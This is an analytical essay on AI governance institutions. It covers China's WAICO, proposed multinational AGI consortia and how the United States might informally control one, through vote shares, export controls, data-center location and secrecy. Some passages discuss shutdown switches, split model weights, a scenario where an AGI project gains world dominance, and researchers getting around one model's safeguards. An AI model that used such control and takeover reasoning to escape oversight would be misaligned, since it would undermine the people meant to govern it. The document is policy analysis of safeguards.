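China's newest institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The government proposed it on July 26, 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended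 the launch and called it a "natural development" of an earlier initiative by Xi.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 37 members in August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Vietnam, but not the United States or any EU country. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out, but the organization was still settling its leadership. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), but it is not yet fully operating.

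The World AI Cooperation Organization's planned work is mostly training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonizing technical standards. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement contains a Chinese diplomatic formula, "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

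Experts disagree about how much this matters. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could make China's approach to AI, which includes strong state control of information, seem normal, and that members could then promote it in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mainly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents, and thinks WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

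Blablová's view fits the evidence better so far, because the organization has announced little besides training. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) makes the related point that China's push to set rules would lack force without its popular AI models. It also reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing plans to greatly expand the organization's membership.

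### Ordinary great-power conduct?

Nearly every method described here has an American or European precedent. The United States has picked every president of the World Bank, Western donors earmark their money, and the IMF's large shareholders have pressured its staff for decades. China also cooperates where it shares interests with other states. Chatham House's *Engage China to Uphold Multilateralism* (2019) cites a British parliamentary committee that found successes in counterproliferation and global health.

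China's aims worry critics more than its methods. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in China's Xinjiang region. China won under the written rules, with the support of many developing countries. If it regularly assembles such majorities, the Council could be unable to examine one of its most powerful members even with all its procedures intact. The United States has also protected itself and its allies from scrutiny, so the difference is partly one of degree. But China objects more broadly to international criticism of how governments treat their own citizens.

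Both views can exaggerate China's ambitions. Ng (2026) argues in *Sino-centric Multilateralism* that China is building deep relationships of its own and is not taking over the role the United States has been giving up since 2025, despite hopes and fears that it would.

Stone's theory explains some of this conduct. It predicts that states with little informal influence will value formal rights, and China spent years seeking a larger share of the votes at the IMF. It also predicts that a state with good alternatives will gain leverage, as China did when Sri Lanka needed its consent. The *Doing Business* affair fits the theory less well, because only seven places in a ranking were at stake for China.

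Stone's theory fits least well in the organizations that China leads. Stone would expect informal overrides there, but so far China has mostly written its advantages into formal terms. It has a formal veto at the AIIB. When it ratified the convention for a new mediation body in Hong Kong in 2025, it declared that it would not submit its WTO disputes there, according to IOMed (2025). This looks more like Ikenberry's lock-in than Stone's informal control. But the AIIB is only a decade old, and no publicly known decision there has involved a conflict between a vital Chinese interest and the bank's rules.

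## Would a multinational AGI consortium meet the conditions the theory assumes?

No governments are jointly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), so we can compare Stone's theory only with proposals. The theory describes an organization with one member far stronger than the rest. That member's stakes can rise suddenly, and it could do fairly well alone, but it still gains from working with its partners and expects to deal with them again. The consortium in the most detailed proposal would probably meet these conditions at first. But if the project succeeded, the United States, its strongest member, might no longer need its partners.

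### Who would vote, host and build

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one highly secure facility as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be in a neutral location such as Singapore, and member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. The proposal has no voting rule and sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

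Another model is Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested and voted, an American company called COMSAT managed the system, and other companies built the satellites under contract.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and includes a draft treaty. The United States and eight allies would found the organization, and companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build the AI under contract. Members would need the organization's approval to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train an AI system. The draft is a work in progress, and its author is sure many details are wrong.

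In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests relying on companies instead. Investors around the world, including governments, would buy shares in one or more AI companies, and some shares would carry far more votes than others. In the main example the company is American, so the US government could still stop it from releasing a dangerous product.

| Proposal | Who votes | Who hosts | Who builds |
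|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | A neutral country such as Singapore | The consortium's own researchers |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026 draft) | Governments, by their share of the equity | The United States has half of the computing power, and the other founders have the rest | Companies under contract |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | The United States, in the main example | The companies that investors own |

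Stone's theory does not fit open global investment well, because the United States could get what it wants through regulation, without bypassing any international organization's rules. Bostrom worries more that the US government would seize a very profitable company, and hopes that influential investors would resist. The draft treaty is a better test of the theory because it sets out members, votes and procedures.

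Governments are discussing much more modest measures than any of these proposals. Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would ask developers to keep AI under human control, disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), the G20 backed an American-led push in September 2026 to favour existing regulators over new ones.

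The United States and China agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they plan to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Governments would not build AI together under either the dialogue or the Manchester Compact.

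### Counting the votes in the 2026 draft

The draft gives the United States 52 percent of the equity. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes are proportional to equity, but only countries can vote.

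Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would decide them alone. It would not need the informal influence it relies on for ordinary loans at the IMF.

Major decisions include setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make a trained model work). In Forethought's summary of the proposal, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could therefore block a major decision alone, but would need five other founders to pass one. Any four of its partners could also block a major decision, however few votes they held.

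Five partners might not bring enough votes to reach two thirds. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points. If the eight partners had equal shares, each would hold just under 1.9 percent. Five of them would bring the total to about 61.4 percent, and all eight would bring it to 67 percent, barely enough. With fewer than eight, the United States would also need votes from non-founding countries.

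This changes if the organization counts only the shares that can vote. Suppose companies buy the whole 23 percent. Countries then hold 77 percent of the equity, and the American share of the votes is 52/77, or about 67.5 percent. The United States would pass the two-thirds test on its own.

Under the summary, the United States would still need the support of five other founders to make a major decision. The text of the draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission may be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but it removes the smaller founders' main protection.

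The draft is also unclear about whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. It reserves equity for these countries but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and they might not be members.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52 percent | No |
| All except the 10 percent for countries in good standing | 57.8 percent | No |
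| All except the 23 percent for sale | 67.5 percent | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6 percent | Yes |

If the countries in good standing can't vote, the United States has two thirds of the vote by itself unless other countries buy more than 11 of the 23 points for sale. The organization would sell these shares in stages, so if unsold shares carry no votes, American control would be strongest at the start, when members choose a company to build the AI and set the first limits on its values.

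### Intelsat's terms

The United States had more votes in Intelsat than the AGI draft would give it. It held 60.1 percent in 1964, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decisions needed American support plus 12.5 percent of the total vote from other members. The others held 39.9 percent at first, so the United States had to win about 31 percent of their votes. Under the AGI draft, if all shares carry votes, it would need 14.7 percentage points from the other members' 48 percent, which is also about 31 percent of their votes.

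Intelsat's rules also stopped the Europeans from blocking some decisions indefinitely. If members had not agreed on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 percent of the vote from other members, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. Even so, according to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously. As at the IMF, we can't tell from this how much the smaller members influenced those decisions before the vote.

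The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite.

In Intelsat, the United States took more at first and gave up influence later. This is nearly the opposite of Ikenberry's bargain, in which the leading state takes less at first so that the order will keep favoring it later.

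### Unequal power and a reversed bargain

Power in the proposed consortium would be very unequal. The United States would hold more than three times as many votes as the other eight founders together, and the companies the draft suggests as possible builders are all American-owned. China could reduce this imbalance by buying a large share, but Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder.

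Stone expects such inequality to make an organization more informal, but the draft divides formal power differently from the organizations Stone studied. In the bargain Stone describes, weaker members get extra formal power in ordinary times and tolerate American control in emergencies. The draft gives the United States outright control of ordinary business and gives its partners a veto over the most important decisions.

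Suppose an American president badly wants to deploy a new model and four founders refuse. Stone's theory predicts that the United States would try to get around them. The partners would have gained little influence over everyday decisions in return, so they would stay only if they valued the profits and access to the technology enough.

Malis and colleagues' model also suggests that other members would rather stay out once the leading state's vote share approaches one half. But a country that stays out of a development bank in the model just keeps its money, while one that stays out of an AGI project would still be affected by whatever the project builds.

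### Stakes that rise and might not fall

American stakes could change quickly, as the theory requires. The same model might be useful for office work, military planning and cyberattacks, and a new version might be much better at all three. Bostrom compares fast AGI development to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. Members would therefore have trouble agreeing in advance on a rule that would keep suiting the United States.

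How much the stakes vary depends on what American leaders expect. Forethought describes one scenario in which they see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, and another in which they think AI could soon improve itself extremely fast. It considers the first more likely. In that case, the consortium would mainly be a way to share costs, and the United States would have less reason to override the rules.

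In the second case, the stakes might rise and stay high. Stone's theory allows for emergencies because they end and the members then return to the ordinary rules. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the other members stayed only if the leading state overrode the rules in at most 20 percent of periods. If every new model seemed vital to American security, the United States might want to override the rules in almost every period.

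### Could the United States do it alone?

American companies are already trying to build AGI, so the United States has a strong outside option. Its partners lack one, and Forethought thinks they would have much less control over AGI and fewer of its benefits if the United States built it alone. This difference gives the United States what Stone calls structural power. Gruber's argument applies too, since allies might join on poor terms just to avoid being left out of an American project, which would be worse for them.

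A state with a strong outside option may still cooperate. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s, and COMSAT had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the allies signed the agreements. But the United States wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the competition for influence in developing countries, and a purely American network would have undermined that goal.

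The reasons to share an AGI project would be more practical. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The United States could pay for that run alone, but might find doing so politically difficult. It would also want secure supplies of chips and access to foreign researchers, which its partners could refuse to provide.

### What the partners could withhold

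In 1964 the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite network, then realized they lacked the technology. The United States needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations, but no ally supplied a technology the United States lacked.

The United States depends much more on its allies for AGI. Forethought names two suppliers that the United States could not replace in 2025: ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines for printing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. The draft makes the Netherlands a founder but leaves out Taiwan, because this might make China more willing to join. TSMC would therefore be based in a place without a founder's vote.

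The partners could threaten to stop supplying the United States, sell to China instead, or close their markets to American AI. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Forethought recommends that they form a group before negotiating with the United States, as the Europeans did in 1964. If a single country stopped its exports, it would lose sales, and the United States might find another supplier for some of those exports.

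These threats mainly affect future supplies. Suppose the United States has 10 million advanced chips and buys 5 million more each year. An embargo would stop the purchases but leave the 10 million running. If AGI needs 30 million chips, the United States is four years of purchases short, and its partners could delay it greatly. If AGI needs 12 million, the United States is only a few months of purchases short, so it could make a small concession, collect the chips and then ignore its partners.

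Forethought notes that the United States' dependence on its partners could end once it owns enough chips to develop AGI, or if it builds its own chip industry. The partners' influence might therefore be greatest before they sign. They could keep some influence by delivering chips and equipment in small batches, though the United States would probably respond by stockpiling them.

Foreign researchers may become less important too. The Prime Minister's Office reported in November 2026 that AI development could be approaching a point where it involves few or no people. If that happens, a ban on working for American projects would have little effect.

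### When success makes partners unnecessary

A leading state has a reason to restrain itself if it expects to need its partners again. At the IMF, the United States can expect more financial crises, and in each one it will want other members' money and support. An AGI consortium might have a single goal, and further cooperation might be much less valuable to the United States once that goal is reached.

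A standard formula from game theory shows why this matters. Suppose cooperation is worth *B* to the United States each year, and *d* is the chance that cooperation will still be worth having the following year. If the United States keeps to the rules, the future benefits it can expect add up to

*Bd* + *Bd*² + *Bd*³ + … = *Bd*/(1 − *d*).

Suppose that breaking the rules would bring a one-time gain but end the cooperation. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the gain is smaller than this sum.

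| Chance that cooperation continues each year | Restraint pays if the one-time gain is below |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99*B* |
| 0.9 | 9*B* |
| 0.5 | *B* |
| 0.1 | About 0.1*B* |

If cooperation is worth 10 a year, the United States would give up a one-time gain of up to 90 when *d* is 0.9, but only up to 10 when *d* is 0.5. As AGI came closer, *d* would fall, because success might soon make the partners unnecessary. The one-time gain would also rise, because what the United States could take from the project would be more valuable. The United States could therefore lose its reason for restraint before the project succeeded.

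The partners could anticipate this. If they knew exactly when the United States would stop needing them, they would expect it to break the rules then and would have little reason to cooperate just before. The United States would then have less reason for restraint in that earlier period, and the same reasoning, applied to each period before it, could prevent cooperation from the start. Uncertainty about the date makes this less likely, but the partners would still want protection that doesn't depend on American goodwill.

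The formula assumes that one breach ends all cooperation. Stone expects members to tolerate occasional overrides. If they do, a breach would be less damaging and the United States would have less reason to hold back. But the United States also trades with these countries and has military alliances with most of them. If it feared losing that trade and those alliances too, it would have more reason to hold back.

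Whether success would really make partners unnecessary depends on what AGI can do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a path with three steps:

1. The project's governing board decides what values to give the AGI and keeps ultimate authority over it.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research, which quickly produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
3. The project becomes strong enough to dominate the world. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly and stop anyone else from developing a similar system.

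A government in control of such a project would not need foreign chips, researchers or soldiers for long, and its alliances would be worth much less to it. Forethought says this is speculative. If progress is slow or competitors soon catch up, the United States would still need suppliers, customers and allies, and Stone's theory would apply to the consortium much as it does to the IMF.

Even in the extreme case, the consortium would gain this power first, and the United States would gain it only by controlling the consortium. To keep the partners necessary, the draft would split the encrypted model among the founders, if technically possible, so that using it would require at least six of them.

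The timing of the final terms could weaken the partners' position. The draft is an interim arrangement, and members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought favors such a delay because people could design better institutions with AGI's help. Waiting made sense for the allies in the 1960s because they expected to become stronger. After AGI, the consortium's partners might be much weaker, and the United States might have little reason to offer them better terms.

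## Through which channels would a leading state control an AGI consortium?

No AGI consortium exists, so any account of how the United States would control one is a prediction. Forethought's 2026 draft treaty would give the United States 52 percent of the equity and let it decide ordinary business alone. It would need other governments' support only for major decisions, such as deploying a model. Stone's theory therefore predicts that the United States would concentrate its informal influence on those decisions. It could settle them before the board met, or act through its own laws, which don't require a consortium vote.

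### Orders to the companies

American companies would probably build the AGI, and they must obey American law whatever the consortium decides. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could use that law.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing one without a law authorizing it.

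Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a power it already had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 letter that barred all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *License to Model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

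The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It disputed the order but obeyed it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

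In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, although the institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June release. A senior American official said the request was made partly because the companies were American. The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

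These two cases suggest how the United States might stop a consortium from sharing a model that its members had voted to share, although neither case involved an international organization and the models belonged to a private company, not to several governments. Such a move would be closer to a bypass than an override, because it would use US law instead of the consortium's procedures. Stone's theory predicts that quiet requests to the contractor would be more common than orders, since requests attract less bad publicity. One warning sign would be partner governments learning about a restriction from the contractor rather than from the board.

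The draft makes the consortium the owner of its models, but the contractor's engineers would still be subject to American law. Members could add a promise not to apply export controls to the project, which would make an order like the one in June a clear breach. However, Congress can pass a later law that overrides a treaty in American courts, and the partners would have no quick way to make a company defy Washington.

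### Half of the computers

The draft puts half of the project's computing power in the United States. A government controls the police, power lines and network connections around any data center in its territory, so it could take one over without winning a vote.

The IMF's location in Washington is a weak precedent for an AGI consortium. It gives American officials easy access to the staff, but the building contains nothing worth seizing. Intelsat may be a model for a safer arrangement. Its members had the right to own and operate their own ground stations, Forethought notes, so each country controlled some of the equipment it relied on. A country whose AI ran only in an American data center would control none of that equipment.

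Location could matter even without a seizure. The draft's list of major decisions does not include which data center trains or stores a model, so the United States could decide this with its 52 percent. I expect it would put the largest training runs and newest models at American sites and leave routine work to the others. It could then have much more than half of the control while hosting only half of the computers.

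Partners would see this in the project's records of which sites do what. They could make the choice of site a major decision, or require every large training run to use data centers in at least two countries. But the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and long distances slow this down, so the United States would have a respectable technical reason to refuse the two-country requirement.

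### Who may see the results

A founder can't use its veto well if it doesn't know what a model can do. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, which is one reason Forethought chose them as founders. The other four partners, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are outside that alliance. Together they have just enough of the founders' votes to block a major decision, but they would probably see test results later or in less detail than the Five Eyes members.

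At the IMF, as Stone found, staff kept the American director better informed than the others. The American framework for testing AI models is more secretive still:

- The National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
- The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't see the criteria, as the British defense institute RUSI points out in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.
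- The administration finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by the time of a September report, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- It later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

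*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026), an article in Lawfare, lists whether developers may share models with foreign governments as an open question. If allies can't read the rule on such sharing, they can't tell whether the United States has broken it.

If the leading state used secrecy to control a consortium, its partners would often have to vote on summaries, and the founders outside the Five Eyes would ask for more delays. Members could prevent this by giving every founder's inspectors the same test results at the same time. Intelsat went further and gave its members free access to all inventions and technical data.

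This would be much harder for an AGI project, because each government with full access gives spies another place to steal the model from. The United States could refuse access for that reason, and its partners would struggle to tell a real concern from a pretext. They might have more success getting it to publish the criteria for restricting access. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office evaluates models under powers set out in a published law.

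### A contractor with something to lose

In the model by Malis and colleagues, officials favor the leading state because they want their proposals approved. An AGI contractor would have stronger reasons to favor the United States, because Washington could approve the contractor's ordinary proposals without any other member's support, and could also buy its other products or restrict their sale. This predicts that the contractor would consult Washington first and drop ideas it expected Washington to dislike.

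COMSAT, which managed Intelsat, is the closest precedent inside an international organization. Congress created the company, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

The events of 2026 show the pressure on AI companies more directly. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. When the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary program now works like licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation,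 reached much the same conclusion.

OpenAI was responding to a request, so its decision does not show that companies anticipate what the government wants. Anthropic's conduct is evidence that companies do not comply automatically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the company took it down only under a legal order, according to Bove.

It would be hard to detect a contractor anticipating Washington's wishes, because the main effect is that some proposals never get written. The board could require the contractor to file the first version of each recommendation before discussing it with any government, but a cautious contractor would already have written that version to please Washington. A second contractor from another country would be a better check, if one could match the American companies. The draft also calls for limits that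 keep the AI from being loyal to any single country, but these would not apply to the people who choose what to propose.

### Declaring an emergency

The draft treaty has no emergency clause. Stone's theory predicts that the United States would act as if the treaty had one, because its own stakes could rise faster than nine governments could agree on a response.

The June order is the nearest example. It took effect at once, rested on national security powers and ended after 18 days. This fits the temporary control that Stone describes. But Anthropic's promises to the government outlasted the order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration approved it in July. In a consortium, each emergency might end but leave the United States with more power than before.

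Observers should therefore check how often the United States declares an emergency and whether the old rules return in full afterward. A treaty clause could help by letting a few founders pause a model while still requiring six to release one. The pause could lapse after two weeks unless the founders renewed it and published their reasons. Conner recommends similar limits for American law, under which the president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the action and face court review.

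Two weeks could still be a long time when AI is progressing very fast. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during such a period could be hugely valuable. If so, a government that kept using a model while its partners waited could gain a great deal. The United States did something similar in June, when American organizations got Mythos back first. In Kleine's account of the EU, governments let a member with nothing to gain judge whether another's emergency is genuine, but no founder of an AGI project would be that neutral.

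### A second program at home

A national AGI program would let the United States bypass the consortium. The United States could also use the program as a threat within the consortium, since partners might approve a model they disliked to keep it from building one alone. Intelsat's members faced a mild version of this problem because their armed forces built separate satellite systems. Those systems did not make the shared one obsolete, whereas a national AGI might make the consortium's AGI obsolete.

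As written, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model would do little to prevent this, though it would restrain the other founders. The list of major decisions does not include approving a larger run or changing the limit, so the United States could do both with its 52 percent. It could also block enforcement of the treaty, which is a major decision. The main remaining check would be its promise to accept oversight showing that its models could not do much AI research, and it could block enforcement of that promise too.

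These are probably oversights. Members could fix them by adding two items to the list and barring an accused state from voting on its own case. The EU had such a rule when its finance ministers voted on the French and German deficits.

A limit on calculations also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ calculations can produce what once took 10²⁷. In Forethought's more dramatic scenario, efficiency might improve 100,000-fold in a year, and then 10²² would be enough. A national program could therefore catch up without breaking the limit. Partners would have to watch for other signs, such as large chip purchases outside the project, classified contracts with its builders, or senior researchers leaving for government work.

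### New terms after the money is spent

Members would invest in proportion to their equity. If the project cost $1 trillion, the eight partners together would pay $150 billion. Suppose they expected to get back $300 billion, but the United States then offered them $100 billion and threatened to leave with the American half of the computers. The $150 billion would already be spent, so the partners would compare the offer only with what they could get if the project collapsed. If that was $40 billion, they would accept the $100 billion, although they would not have joined on those terms.

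In Intelsat, by contrast, the United States gave up its dominant position, as it had expected to. The interim agreements obliged it to call a conference on permanent terms, which had to protect members' investments and give them all a say in policy. The conference settled disputed clauses by a two-thirds majority. Intelsat is good evidence for Ikenberry's view that a leading state can keep a promise to share power, though the shrinking American lead made this promise easier to keep.

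If the United States delayed the talks on permanent terms, or offered access to new models only to partners that accepted its version of those terms, that would be an early warning. Paying in installments would help partners for as long as the project needed their money. They could also insist that the interim votes and vetoes continue until everyone agrees on replacements, because the draft sets a deadline for permanent terms but has no such fallback. Even with that fallback, the United States could stop needing anything from its partners while they still had their votes.

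### Switches, split weights and supermajorities

By Stone's logic, a good safeguard makes overrides harder without driving the leading state out of the consortium. Forethought's summary includes three safeguards that might do this: shared shutdown switches, model weights that no founder can use alone, and supermajorities for major decisions. The treaty text includes only the supermajorities, in a weaker form.

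The shutdown switches would let founders respond if the United States seized the data centers. But many of the switches' connections would run through buildings that American guards could enter first. A shutdown also might not erase the model, so the United States might be able to restart the computers.

Under the arrangement in the summary, all the founders' leaders have access to the switches, but it is unclear whether one founder could act alone. Requiring all nine to agree would let the United States block a shutdown, while letting any one act alone would mean that a single mistake could stop the project. Suppose each founder independently has a 2 percent chance each year of triggering a shutdown by accident or through hacking. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown a year is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. If two founders had to act together, the chance that at least two would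 do so wrongly in the same year would be about 1.3 percent. Any two partners could still respond to a seizure, and the United States would have less reason to reject the arrangement.

Splitting the encrypted weights would require six founders to cooperate before anyone could use the model, so the five founders in the Five Eyes would be one short. This protects a stored copy well. But with ordinary methods, computers have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of those computers would be in the United States. A government that seized a data center in use might get a working copy. The contractor's engineers could also retrain the model. If that took four months on chips the United States already had, splitting the weights would delay the United States by four months.

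Supermajorities are the easiest of the three for the United States to accept, because it keeps its veto. They don't affect requests to contractors, secret test results or other matters that never reach a vote.

The three safeguards together would probably pass Stone's test in the project's first years, while the United States still needed its partners. Near AGI, when the partners most needed protection, a safeguard strict enough to stop a US override might push the United States into a national program.

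Measures that expose an override without blocking it might last longer. For example, every founder could automatically receive a log of who used a model and for what. The log would give the United States little reason to leave, but it would protect the partners only if bad publicity mattered more to Washington than it has at the WTO.

### Would partners accept 52 percent?

Malis and colleagues assume that the leading state has less than half the votes. They say their results also hold for other majority thresholds, as long as that state can neither pass nor block a decision alone. The draft meets neither condition, since the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block major ones alone.

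In the model, as the leading state's share approaches one half, the value of membership to the others approaches

τ(μ − *k*),

where τ is the share of projects that the leading state favors, μ is the value of an average project and *k* is its cost to the other members. Quality no longer affects which projects pass, so members get only the average. If μ is 3, *k* is 4 and the leading state favors half of the projects, membership is worth −0.5. A country that gets 0 by staying out will not join.

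This result depends on the model's assumption that the outside option is never worth less than zero. If an AGI built by the United States alone would instead leave a country 8 worse off, membership at −0.5 would be much better, and joining would be poor evidence that the country trusted the organization.

Under the AGI draft, the United States would also give up less voting power relative to its contribution than it did at the IMF's founding. According to Malis and colleagues, it then provided about 60 percent of the Fund's money and accepted about 30 percent of the votes. Under the draft, it would provide 52 percent of the money and, if all shares carried votes, hold the same share of the votes.

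### Early signs that would favor each theory

Ikenberry's theory predicts more durable restraint than Stone's. But both predict that the United States will sign rules that protect its partners and follow them when little is at stake, so a first year without serious disputes would be weak evidence for either theory. How the United States acts when the rules conflict with its important interests would be more informative.

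| Early event | Ikenberry's prediction | Stone's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four partners block a model that the United States badly wants to deploy | It waits, or changes the model to satisfy them | It finds a way around them, and they stay in the project |
| Tests show that a model has important military uses | All founders see the results together | American officials see them first and decide what to share |
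| Partners protest against an order to the contractor | The United States withdraws it, even though it still wants the restriction | It withdraws the order only after its stakes have fallen |
| A US president hostile to the consortium takes office | Domestic groups and allies make leaving slow and costly | The United States stays if it can still get exceptions |

If the United States took over the project at the first serious disagreement and the partners left, both theories would have failed. That outcome would fit Schweller's view that institutions can't bind a state strong enough to ignore them.

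The dispute over British testing resembles the third case in the table, but it does not favor either theory. The administration reversed its request within weeks, perhaps because an ally had objected, or perhaps because it had finished its own tests and no longer needed the restriction. We would need to know whether American officials still wanted to keep the models from Britain when they reversed the request.

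A consortium could make such tests easier by asking each founder to record, before every major decision, what it wanted and how much it cared. The United States might understate its interest in a model it planned to obtain by other means, but its spending on chips and military projects that depended on that model would be harder to hide, at least if its partners were allowed to see the budgets.
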